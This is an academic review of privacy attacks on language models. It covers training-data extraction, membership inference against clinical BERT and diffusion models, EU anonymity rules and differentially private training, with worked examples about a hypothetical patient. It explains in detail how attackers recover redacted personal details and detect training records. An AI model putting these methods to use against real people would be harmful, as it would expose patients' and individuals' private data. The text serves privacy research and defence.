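One version was fine-tuned with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can change the model. It produced at most 1.4% of the items, but its text was also much less coherent and varied, which may partly explain the decrease. The generation method gave BERT only the words to the left of each gap, although BERT had been trained with words on both sides. The results show that this kind of attack works badly on fine-tuned BERT, but they do not rule out a better one.

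### Why BERT is hard to extract from

An autoregressive model generates text the way it trains, so each memorized word helps it predict the next. BERT trains with most of the surrounding text visible and has no natural order for writing a passage from scratch. Sampling methods fill a row of masks with guesses, then repeatedly hide some words and guess again. If the first guesses are wrong, each later prediction depends on text that never appeared in training.

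BERT might predict the words "Corrigan's disease" when given every other word of the sentence in a patient's note. But an attacker who knows only her name cannot supply those words, and BERT is unlikely to generate them by chance. The model could therefore contain the diagnosis without this attacker being able to extract it.

BERT also lacks a convenient way to identify a memorized sentence after generating it. The attack on GPT-2 relied on the probability that the model assigned to a whole passage, which an autoregressive model calculates by multiplying its predictions from left to right. For BERT, the usual substitute masks each word $w_t$ of a sentence $W$ in turn and adds up the log probabilities:

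$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_t \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t}),$$

where $W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with that word hidden. As *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) explains, turning this score into a probability for the sentence requires

$$P(W) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{PLL}(W)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{W'} e^{\mathrm{PLL}(W')},$$

where the second sum runs over every possible sentence. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $10^{89}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so no one can calculate $Z$. An attacker can still compare scores, but a high score may only mean that the words of a sentence make one another easy to guess.

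Masked models can still memorize single words. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained masked and autoregressive models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction given its context in the training text. Larger models of both types generally memorized more of a set of Wikipedia articles before their predictions on new text began to get worse (overfitting). The masked models eventually predicted more than 70% of the hidden tokens in their training text correctly.

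This measure is accuracy on the training data, so it overstates counterfactual memorization. Tirumala and colleagues also found, more worryingly for privacy, that an autoregressive model with 355 million parameters reached high accuracy on nouns, names and numbers sooner than on verbs and adjectives. They suggest that nouns, names and numbers identify particular examples, but they did not report this analysis for masked models.

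### Masked and autoregressive models compared

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared memorization in T5, a masked model, and GPT-Neo, an autoregressive one. T5 learns to restore deleted pieces of text, as BERT does, but has a second network that writes out the answer. Of the sequences that appeared 100 times in the training data, T5 with 3 billion parameters had memorized 3.5%, and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion had memorized 53.6%.

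The two figures measure different abilities. GPT-Neo had to produce the next 50 tokens of a passage. T5 had to restore the 15% of tokens randomly removed from a passage, or 30 tokens for a passage of 200. In both tests, a single wrong token counted as failure.

This strict standard can make a model look safer than it is. A model could fail the test on nearly every passage and still restore most single words, and a patient's diagnosis may be only one or two words long. As an illustration, if T5's 30 predictions per passage were independent, which they are not, it would need to get about 89% of the tokens right to restore 3.5% of the passages completely.

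The models also trained on different text: T5 used C4, a filtered collection of web pages, while GPT-Neo used the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources. Data can matter a lot even between models of the same kind. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, another autoregressive family, on passages from the Pile. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile, but its developers had removed duplicates, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorized a smaller share of the passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. The gap between T5 and GPT-Neo may therefore be due as much to the data as to masking.

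Some of T5's successes did not involve memorizing anything interesting. T5 restored sequences with 138 to 158 copies in the training data more often than sequences with 159 to 196 copies. Carlini and colleagues found that most sequences in the first group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict. They used GPT-2, which had trained on other data, as a control for GPT-Neo. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the test passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes must have come from its training text.

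Extraction also depends on how much text the attacker supplies. A 6-billion-parameter model in the GPT-Neo family completed 33% of the passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450. Later training can also change the result. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found that training autoregressive models on harmless facts made it easier to extract email addresses they had memorized much earlier. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that a different attack, or the same attack on a later version of the model, would also fail.

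### Masked diffusion models given only a prefix

Masked diffusion models lack one of BERT's protections, because their training prepares them to write whole passages. The masked objective doesn't prevent exact copying either. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) reports that such a model, trained on small sets of photographs, reproduced its training images both from heavily masked versions and without any part of the image to start from. Small training sets encourage memorization, so the result is weak evidence of how often a large text model would do this.

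Luo and colleagues made a much fairer comparison than the one between T5 and GPT-Neo. They trained a masked diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same text with the same tokens and amount of computation. They then trained both models for one pass over Enron emails. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address and estimated its chance of completing the address exactly. They counted an address as extractable if 10,000 attempts would have at least a 50% chance of producing it, which requires a success rate of only about 1 in 14,000 per attempt.

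Of 3,000 addresses, the autoregressive model could complete 213 and the diffusion model 16. Of 3,000 phone numbers, the autoregressive model could complete 5 and the diffusion model none. After the same fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA could complete 179 addresses, fewer than the much smaller autoregressive model could, even though LLaDA had trained on about 150 times as much text. Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking interrupts long stretches of text during training, while next-word training matches the task of continuing a prefix.

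These counts depend on how many tokens the diffusion model restores at once. If it fills the gap in $N$ steps and restores the set of positions $\Delta_k$ at step $k$, its chance of recovering the exact text $x$ along that path is

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \prod_{i \in \Delta_k} P(x_i \mid x_{U_{k-1}}),$$

where $U_{k-1}$ is the set of positions already visible before that step. Tokens restored in the same step cannot help to predict one another.

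Suppose an address is missing two tokens, which the model would predict correctly with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 when both are hidden. Restoring them in a single step gets both right 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. If having the correct first token raises the probability of the second to 0.9, restoring them in two steps succeeds 45% of the time. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order, splitting steps into smaller ones never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that more correct tokens never make the remaining ones harder to predict. In the Enron test, restoring the whole address in one step reduced the number of addresses LLaDA recovered from 179 to 9. Fast generation in a few large steps therefore makes memorized text harder to extract but does not remove it from the model.

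Luo and colleagues checked that the test detected memorization by comparing Enron emails with unseen messages from a spam collection. The models generally gave the Enron text a higher chance of recovery. But spam differs from office email in style and vocabulary, so the models having learned Enron's general writing style could explain part of the difference. Enron emails held out of training would be a better control.

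### When the attacker has the redacted text

A test that supplies only a prefix suits autoregressive models but ignores the main strength of masked diffusion models, which is filling gaps. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) therefore gave the models text on both sides of the gap. They fine-tuned LLaDA and the 7-billion-parameter diffusion model Dream on 10,000 Enron emails for five passes, and did the same with Llama 2, an autoregressive model of similar size.

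Their most severe test assumes an attacker has the training text with personal details blacked out, for example because a court ordered its release. The table gives the percentage of email addresses that each model recovered exactly. In the second row, the model generates 16 completions from the preceding text and keeps the one that best fits the text that follows.

| What the model uses | Llama 2 | LLaDA | Dream |
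|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the address | 35.9 | 16.3 | 2.9 |
| Text before, then 16 guesses ranked with the text after | 49.9 | 23.4 | 4.7 |
| All the surrounding text at once | – | 40.5 | 10.8 |

Given only the preceding text, Llama 2 leaked more than twice as much as LLaDA, in line with Luo and colleagues' results. The diffusion models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details when given all the surrounding text. LLaDA then recovered more addresses than Llama 2 had from the preceding text alone, but fewer than Llama 2 did when it could rank its guesses. The earlier finding that diffusion models leak less therefore holds when an attacker knows only the beginning of a passage, but the gap is much smaller when the attacker has the redacted document.

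Before fine-tuning on the emails, LLaDA recovered only 1.4% of the addresses from the same surrounding text, so almost all of its success depended on that training. But it may not have memorized every address it recovered. Many companies build addresses from employees' names, and an email often contains the recipient's name, so a model that has learned such a rule from other emails could work out an address it had never seen. Testing the fine-tuned model on unseen Enron emails would show how often this happens.

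Phone numbers are stronger evidence, because a person's name gives no clue to them. After fine-tuning, LLaDA's recovery rate rose from 0.3% to 28.9%, and Dream's from 0.1% to 35.8%. Some numbers probably appeared in several emails, and the models trained on a small dataset for five passes. Both make memorization more likely, so a model would probably leak a smaller share of a large pre-training corpus. But if a hospital fine-tuned a diffusion model on its notes this way, it could not safely assume that details redacted from published copies would stay hidden.

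Exact recovery of longer passages remained rare. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA on samples from the Pile, then hid half the tokens in 100-token passages. The model restored 0.18% of the passages exactly when given the first half, and 0.41% when given the beginning and the end. When the hidden tokens were scattered randomly, it restored 56% of them but only 0.37% of the passages. T5 similarly filled in many words of passages it almost never reproduced in full.

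Because these models can predict text from what follows it, they can also reveal users' prompts. After training on pairs of prompts and responses, LLaDA reconstructed 3.4% of the prompts exactly from the responses alone, and Dream reconstructed 1.8%. Further training on ordinary instructions reduced LLaDA's recovery of email addresses from the earlier fine-tuning data but hardly changed its recovery of phone numbers.

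These results do not contradict the negative findings on BERT. Diera and colleagues also used Enron emails, but they trained their models to sort the emails into folders, whereas Wang and Asokan trained theirs to restore the words. The clinical BERT models did train on the words of the notes, but they were far smaller than LLaDA, and most of the attacks on them supplied little of the original text. Nakamura and colleagues' attempt to restore removed names comes closest to Wang and Asokan's test. No one has run that test on BERT and a diffusion model with the same data and number of training passes, so it remains unclear how much model size, repetition and training method each contribute.

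### Training an autoregressive model to fill gaps

*Fill-in-the-middle* training gives an autoregressive model some of a masked model's abilities. The training software splits a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, and puts the middle last. The model still predicts one token at a time, but when it predicts the middle, it has the text on both sides as context. Developers of coding assistants use this method so that a model can insert code into an existing file.

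von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same 103 billion tokens, one from left to right and the other with fill-in-the-middle. The text included excerpts from old books that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then supplied 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the right 32. A continuation counted as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%.

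The left-to-right model had 3,279 extractable continuations and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230, both about 1% or less of those tested. The order reversed for excerpts that appeared 128 times, although the fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to overtake the other model on longer targets. Von Arx and Dieudonné's explanation is that the left-to-right model trains on the same sequence every time, while fill-in-the-middle training splits each copy of an excerpt at different points. This spreads the model's learning over many partial reconstructions, so it predicts fewer long ones with confidence.

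Text before the gap helped the autoregressive model with fill-in-the-middle training more than text after it. The model's ability to predict the missing words fell much more when the researchers replaced the beginning with an unrelated passage than when they replaced the end. LLaDA, a masked model, recovered passages about equally well from their first and second halves, so adding fill-in-the-middle training evidently does not make an autoregressive model behave like a masked one.

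The two models scored almost the same on eight standard tests of language ability, even though one had about a third fewer extractable continuations. A training method can thus reduce exact recall without a visible loss in performance. The comparison is limited because the repeated text came from old books, and the tests probably covered little of their content. If the tests had required facts from those books, the difference in recall might have affected the scores.

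## Tests of whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text, such as a patient's note, and tests whether the model was trained on it. Unlike extraction, this does not require the model to produce the record.

The simplest test counts a text as part of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. But a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict, and training on a text usually lowers its loss by less than the loss varies between texts. A low threshold therefore misses unusual texts that were in the training data, such as a sentence about a beekeeper with brucellosis, and a high threshold flags ordinary texts that the model never saw.

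### Comparing the model with a reference

Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that this weakness explains why earlier tests on masked models were inconclusive. They corrected for it with a *reference model*, trained on similar language but not on the records in question. A text that is inherently hard to predict should be hard for both models, so if only the target model predicts it well, that model was probably trained on it.

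For a text $s$, a target model with parameters $\theta$ and a reference model with parameters $\theta_R$, the test uses the likelihood ratio

$$L(s) = \log\frac{p(s;\theta_R)}{p(s;\theta)}.$$

A low $L(s)$ means the target gives the text a higher probability than the reference does. The attacker classifies the text as a member if $L(s)$ is at or below a threshold $t$.

A masked model does not directly give the probability of a whole text. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore calculated a score, $E(s;\theta)$, called the *energy*. They hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the model's losses on them, and averaged the result over ten random masks. As with the sentence score described earlier, turning the energy into a probability, $p(s;\theta) = e^{-E(s;\theta)}/Z_\theta$, requires a constant $Z_\theta$ that no one can calculate. Substituting this into the ratio gives

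$$L(s) = E(s;\theta) - E(s;\theta_R) + \log Z_\theta - \log Z_{\theta_R}.$$

The two unknown terms depend on the models but not on the text, so they add the same amount to every text's score. They do not change the ranking, and the attacker can ignore them when choosing the threshold.

Suppose Ilse Corrigan's note has an energy of 9.0 under the hospital's model and 12.5 under the reference model, while a routine note from outside the training data has energies of 4.0 and 4.3. Under the hospital's model alone, any threshold that flags Corrigan's note also flags the routine one. Subtracting the reference energy from the hospital model's energy gives −3.5 for Corrigan's note and −0.3 for the routine one, so a threshold of −2 separates them. If the unknown terms added 50 to both differences, they would become 46.5 and 49.7, and a threshold of 48 would give the same result.

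To choose the threshold, the attacker scores texts known to be outside the training data and decides what false-positive rate to accept. At a rate of 10%, the test wrongly flags one in ten texts that were not in the training data.

### Results on clinical BERT

Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked the clinical BERT models from which Lehman and colleagues had tried to extract patients' conditions. They used a BERT model trained on biomedical texts from PubMed as the reference. In the main test, they compared 4,072 text sequences from 99 patients in the training data with 4,072 from 89 patients whose notes Lehman's group had kept out of training. They averaged the results over ten draws from the training data.

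They also tested non-members from i2b2, a separate collection of medical notes. The table includes tests on single sequences and tests that combine all of a patient's sequences. AUC measures how reliably a test ranks members above non-members. The last two columns give the percentage of members found when the threshold is set to allow 10% false positives.

| Unit tested | Source of non-members | AUC, loss | AUC, ratio | Members found, loss | Members found, ratio |
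|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Held-out MIMIC-III | 0.662 | 0.900 | 15.6 | 79.2 |
| Sequence | i2b2 | 0.812 | 0.881 | 39.0 | 69.9 |
| Patient | Held-out MIMIC-III | 0.915 | 0.992 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Patient | i2b2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100 | 100 |

At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, the ratio test still identified 60.4% of the member sequences, while loss alone identified 1.1%. Shorter texts were harder to classify. On sequences of 10 to 20 tokens, the ratio test's AUC was 0.830, while loss alone was barely better than guessing, at 0.516. Using a larger BERT or training it for longer changed the ratio test's AUC by less than 0.01.

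These figures come from a test in which half the candidates were members. An attacker searching a large population would face many more non-members than members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidate sequences were members, the test would find about 79 of them at a 10% false-positive rate, but it would also wrongly flag about 990 non-members, so only 7% of the flagged sequences would be members. At a 1% false-positive rate, about 38% would be members.

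Combining a patient's notes makes the test much stronger because random errors on separate sequences partly cancel out. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that membership tests on large language models work only when the tester pools several documents. The patient-level ratio test found all 99 training patients and wrongly flagged about 7 of the 89 others. But it used more than 40 sequences per patient on average, and few outsiders would have that much of someone's medical record.

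### How the choice of non-members affects the result

Pooling also magnifies any systematic difference between the two groups. Loss alone perfectly separated training patients from i2b2 patients, but not from held-out MIMIC-III patients. This is probably because i2b2 notes differ in style, so the test could partly be measuring which dataset a note came from rather than whether it was in the training data. The held-out MIMIC-III patients are the better comparison, although 89 is a small sample.

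A version of clinical BERT trained with the patient's name at the start of every sentence shows the same problem more clearly. The ratio test's AUC rose from 0.900 to 0.960 on this model, but the non-members had no names attached. The target model had been trained on sentences that start with a name and the reference model had not, so the test could have separated members from non-members by format alone. The higher AUC therefore may not mean that adding names increases leakage. A fair test would add names to the non-members too.

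The ratio test's results also depend on the reference model. When Mireshghallah and colleagues replaced the biomedical reference with ordinary BERT, the share of members the test found fell from 79.2% to 71.5%. Neither reference had trained on hospital notes. An ideal reference would have trained on notes from other patients in the same hospital, so that the ratio would reflect exposure to particular records rather than knowledge of how the hospital's doctors write.

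### Weaker signals in large autoregressive models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, applied five membership tests to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Almost all AUC values were below 0.6, except on computer code. Comparing the model with a reference model generally worked best, but this test's AUC for the largest Pythia model was 0.558 on a sample of the whole training collection.

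One reason is that Pythia trained for about one pass over a huge corpus, whereas the masked models in earlier studies had trained for more than ten. The attacks worked better when Duan and colleagues tested models that had made more passes over the same text. Another reason is that members and non-members overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 41.0% of those in the biomedical non-members. The training data can therefore contain many parts of a text without containing the whole text.

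A suitable reference model is also hard to find for these models. It should be trained on text that is similar to the target's but does not overlap with it, and most developers collect their text from the web. Hospital notes are not normally on the web, so a clinical model may be easier to attack.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether earlier attacks had failed only because they were too weak. They trained more than 4,000 autoregressive models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed collection, so members and non-members differed only by chance. For each text, the researchers compared the target model's loss on it with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained with the text and some without. This is close to the comparison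 that defines counterfactual memorization.

Even this compute-intensive attack had an AUC below 0.7 when the models trained for one pass on the recommended amount of data. Against a model with 140 million parameters, close in size to the smaller BERT, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten passes over the same data.

These results weaken the case for treating 0.90 as typical of language models. They do not contradict the 0.90 result itself, because BERT-style models are small, make many passes over their training text and, in a hospital, train on a fairly narrow collection. Hayes and colleagues object, however, that the clinical study used only one reference model, which makes its judgments less precise. In their tests, using eight reference models instead of one improved the AUC by 13.3%.

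In the experiment, of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attack can therefore identify a text as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

### Leakage through a downstream classifier

A hospital might keep its pre-trained encoder private and let outsiders use only a classifier built on it. In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Xin, Li and colleagues tested whether the classifier's outputs could still reveal the encoder's pre-training data. They fine-tuned public versions of BERT and three related models to classify text, find names or answer questions.

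The attack assumes the attacker already has some of the pre-training text. Xin and colleagues fed each fine-tuned model 30,000 known pre-training passages from books and Wikipedia, along with 15,000 texts from other datasets. They then trained a small network to distinguish the two groups from the model's outputs. In tests on new examples with BERT, about 77% of the texts the network labelled as pre-training data were labelled correctly when the model was fine-tuned for text classification, and about 87% when it was fine-tuned for either of the other two tasks.

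The non-members in this test included film reviews and sentences written to test grammar. A network could learn to tell these from books and Wikipedia even if BERT had memorized nothing. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 paraphrase pre-training passages and used the paraphrases as non-members. The attack's accuracy on BERT was then only 56 to 61% for the three classification tasks, where guessing would score 50%, but it remained at 83% for finding names and answering questions.

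The higher figures may still not measure membership, because many original passages in the published examples have no punctuation, while the paraphrases do. A model that finds names returns an output for every word, which could expose such differences. Another check used stories from the web as non-members, and accuracy ranged from 64 to 92%, but the stories also came from a different source than BERT's books. A convincing test would pre-train an encoder on a random half of one collection and use the other half as non-members.

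More outputs probably help an attacker. A sentiment classifier returns a few probabilities per text, while a name-finding model returns some for every word. The attack also became somewhat less accurate with more fine-tuning, which changes the encoder further. A hospital that exposes only an "infection" or "no infection" score therefore reveals less than one that releases the encoder, but the score may still leak information about the training data.

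### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are easier to test because they can fill in any set of hidden words. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on several kinds of text and used the original models as references. On scientific papers, LLaDA's loss alone did no better than guessing. Dividing it by the reference model's loss gave an AUC of 0.597, and the paper's own attack reached 0.850.

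The improvement came from how the attack combined the evidence. The difference between the two models depends heavily on which words are hidden, and in the test it varied more between masks than between members and non-members. The attack therefore used 16 masks, hiding from 5% to 50% of the text. For each mask, it drew 128 small groups of hidden tokens and counted how often the fine-tuned model predicted a group better than the reference model did. Fine-tuning makes specialized terms easier to predict in any text on the subject. Counting these cases instead of averaging the differences prevents a few such terms from dominating the result.

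Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, got better results with less computation. They hid the words that the reference model was least sure of, since training on a text makes the most difference there, and limited how much any one word could contribute. Across six kinds of text, the average AUC was 0.902 for LLaDA and 0.942 for Dream. Without the reference model, their best AUCs were 0.609 and 0.638. The need for a reference model does little to protect a hospital that fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can download the original and use it as the reference.

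A membership inference attack can also work when the attacker doesn't know which texts the target trained on. Shailesh K (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, fine-tuned a diffusion model with 600 million parameters and trained a classifier on measurements of how the model's loss changed as more words were hidden. The classifier's average AUC was 0.878 when it learned from known members of the target's training data and 0.858 when it learned only from three substitute models fine-tuned on other texts. This attack needs access to the target model's internal values, which an attacker has if the weights are public.

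All three studies tested fine-tuning, usually on about 1,000 documents, which encourages memorization. Shailesh K also chose non-members that shared few phrases with the training texts, and Duan and colleagues had found that such non-members are easier to distinguish from members. The results point to a privacy risk for small private datasets, but they don't measure how much a diffusion model reveals about its pre-training corpus.

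### Memorization that extraction misses

In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both membership and extraction tests on the same models. One was DNABERT-2, a masked encoder with 117 million parameters that learns to restore hidden pieces of DNA. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 sequences plus 100 random ones, each included 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. They then gave the model the start of each random sequence and searched for the rest.

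The attack recovered 9 to 17% of the planted sequences, depending on the dataset, and did no better with 20 copies than with one. Some of these recoveries may be due to chance, since real memorization should increase with repetition. Still, the model was more confident on the planted sequences than on unseen DNA, where its perplexity was 1.51 to 1.61 times as high. A membership test on its ordinary training sequences had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74.

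A small autoregressive model showed the opposite pattern. The extraction attack recovered 8 to 12% of the sequences planted once and 88 to 100% of those planted 20 times, but the model's perplexity was almost the same on planted and unseen DNA. Extraction alone would not have detected most of what DNABERT-2 retained, and perplexity alone would not have detected the leak from the autoregressive model.

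Nemecek and colleagues suggest that masked training spreads information about a sequence across its context, so the opening alone is not enough to retrieve it. They acknowledge that they did not isolate this cause, because the models also differ in size and in how they divide DNA into tokens. DNABERT-2 had a perplexity of 2.69 on unseen random DNA, where the best possible guess gives 4 because the four letters are equally likely and follow no pattern. Its input therefore probably included some of the letters it was scored on. The difference in perplexity between planted and unseen sequences is still meaningful if the researchers scored both in the same way, but it may not show how well the model would restore fully hidden DNA.

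### What membership reveals about a person

Learning that someone's record is in a dataset reveals the most when everyone in it has something in common, such as being a patient on an infectious-disease ward. Nemecek and colleagues describe an earlier case in genetics, a 2008 study that detected a person's DNA in a mixture even when it made up only 0.1% of the total. The US National Institutes of Health then restricted public access to summary data from genetic studies. DNA also carries information about relatives who never took part.

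An attacker often learns less from testing a single hospital note. To test Corrigan's note, an attacker needs its text, which already contains her diagnosis. The test could still reveal where she was treated if the attacker doesn't know this and got the text from another source, such as a letter to an insurer. Corrigan herself could also use the test to help show that the hospital had used her records without permission.

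A model may have retained information about a person even if a membership test is negative. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in training texts, the tests classified the altered versions as non-members with high confidence. A model could therefore have learned a patient's diagnosis from one document even though a test on a slightly different document is negative.

### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

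EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a hospital has a strong reason to argue that its model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. It asked regulators to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024).

A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical methods, and an "insignificant" likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer should document this assessment, according to IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*.

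Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* lists membership inference among the methods to consider. An AUC of 0.90 would therefore be evidence against a claim of anonymity, but it would not be conclusive, because "insignificant" sets no numerical limit and the work on autoregressive models shows that a successful membership test does not mean extraction is likely. Given the results on clinical BERT and DNABERT-2, a hospital also could not rely on failed extraction alone to claim anonymity.

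In July 2026, the board adopted a draft of more general guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and opened it for public comment until 30 October. The draft follows the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it.

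If regulators apply this reasoning to models, the hospital's encoder might be personal data for an insurer that holds patients' letters and can run a ratio test, but anonymous for a company with no such records. Publishing the weights would make it harder to argue that the encoder is anonymous, because the hospital could no longer control who combines it with other information. Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026) reports that EU institutions are also negotiating reforms that could change what counts as personal data.

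## Training with less memorization and measuring the cost

A hospital that cannot show that its model is safe to release can train a new one with a method that limits memorization. Differential privacy gives the strongest protection but reduces accuracy the most. Methods that reduce accuracy less change which words the model learns to predict or which text it trains on, but they offer no formal guarantee.

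### What differential privacy guarantees

Anil, Ghazi and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT*, give the standard definition. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two training sets that differ by a single example. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(X) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(X') \in S] + \delta.$$

Researchers call $\epsilon$ the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The second number, $\delta$, is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

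Suppose that 1% of models trained without Ilse Corrigan's note would predict "brucellosis" as her illness. With $\epsilon = 2$, the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 7.4, so at most 7.4% of models trained with the note would predict it, ignoring $\delta$. Her counterfactual memorization score, the difference between the two rates, is then at most 0.064. With $\epsilon = 5.36$, the factor is about 213, which rules out almost nothing in this case but still limits rarer predictions. If one in 10,000 models trained without the note would predict brucellosis, at most 2.1% of models trained with it would.

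The guarantee covers one example, and a developer decides what counts as an example. If Corrigan's diagnosis appears in two examples, the budget for the pair doubles, and with $\epsilon = 2$ the factor rises from 7.4 to about 55. A patient with 40 notes therefore gets little protection from a guarantee that covers single notes.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

In ordinary training, each example in a batch produces a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights, and the software applies their average. An unusual example can produce a very large gradient. Hu, Habernal and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Differentially Private Natural Language Models*, describe the usual remedy, DP-SGD. It shortens every gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the sum:

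$$\hat{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \hat{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ for each weight.

Suppose a model has two weights and a batch has four notes. Three routine notes each have the gradient (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. Corrigan's note has the gradient (4, −3), with length 5. If $C = 1$, the routine gradients stay as they are, and hers shrinks to (0.8, −0.6). The sum is (1.7, 0.6), compared with (0.9, 1.2) without her note. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the random draw is (0.4, −0.3), the noisy sum is (2.1, 0.3), and the update is a quarter of that. Her note can move the sum by at most 1, and the noise makes that change harder to detect.

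The example also shows why private training needs large batches. With four notes, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.125 per weight, a large fraction of the size of the routine gradients. With 4,000 notes and the same $\sigma$, it would be 0.000125. Larger batches use each note more often, so the noise must rise somewhat to keep the same privacy budget, but the average gradient is still less noisy. The average mainly preserves directions that many notes share, so an example whose gradient points in its own direction, as those of Feldman's singletons do, contributes almost nothing.

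### Private versions of BERT and T5

Anil and colleagues pre-trained the larger BERT in this way on books and Wikipedia. Each protected example was a 128-token pair of sentences. With $\epsilon = 5.36$, the model restored 60.5% of hidden words, compared with about 70% for ordinary BERT.

Batch size affected accuracy more than the privacy budget did. With about 65,000 examples per batch, raising $\epsilon$ from 1.08 to 10.6 increased the share of hidden words the model predicted correctly from 33.2% to 42.9%. The model that reached 60.5% used batches of two million. Over 20,000 steps, it processed about 42 billion examples, roughly 91 times as many as ordinary BERT needed to reach 70%. Noise also tends to enlarge the weights, and in BERT's normalized layers larger weights shrink the gradients, so training stalls. Anil and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay than usual.

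The privacy guarantee is weaker than stated for two reasons. The researchers chose their training settings using 30 trial runs without accounting for the privacy loss from that choice. The corpus also had 346 million sentence pairs but only 389 million different sentences, so each sentence appeared in nearly two pairs on average, and its effective privacy budget was correspondingly larger.

Anil and colleagues didn't test downstream tasks or memorization, so their ten-point gap doesn't show how much accuracy a private BERT would lose on GLUE. Other early studies did test downstream tasks, according to a survey by Hu and colleagues. Hoory's group (2021) used a private BERT to find medical terms in clinical text, and Ponomareva's group (2022) tested a privately pre-trained T5 on language understanding. Hoory's group also added noise to the word counts used to build its vocabulary, because a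 vocabulary can reveal a rare name. Hu and colleagues still found a large gap in accuracy between private and ordinary versions of BERT.

Private fine-tuning reduces performance much less than private pre-training. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reports that public pre-trained models, fine-tuned with differential privacy on moderately sized datasets, outperformed strong baselines trained without differential privacy. The model has already learned the language in pre-training, so it only has to learn the task from the private examples. But the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A hospital could protect its labelled notes this way, provided that it had not pre-trained the model on the same patients' records.

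### VaultGemma

Google applied differential privacy throughout the pre-training of VaultGemma, an open autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy budget of $\epsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each update used about 518,000 sequences. The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy, in percent, with that of two models trained without differential privacy.

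| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
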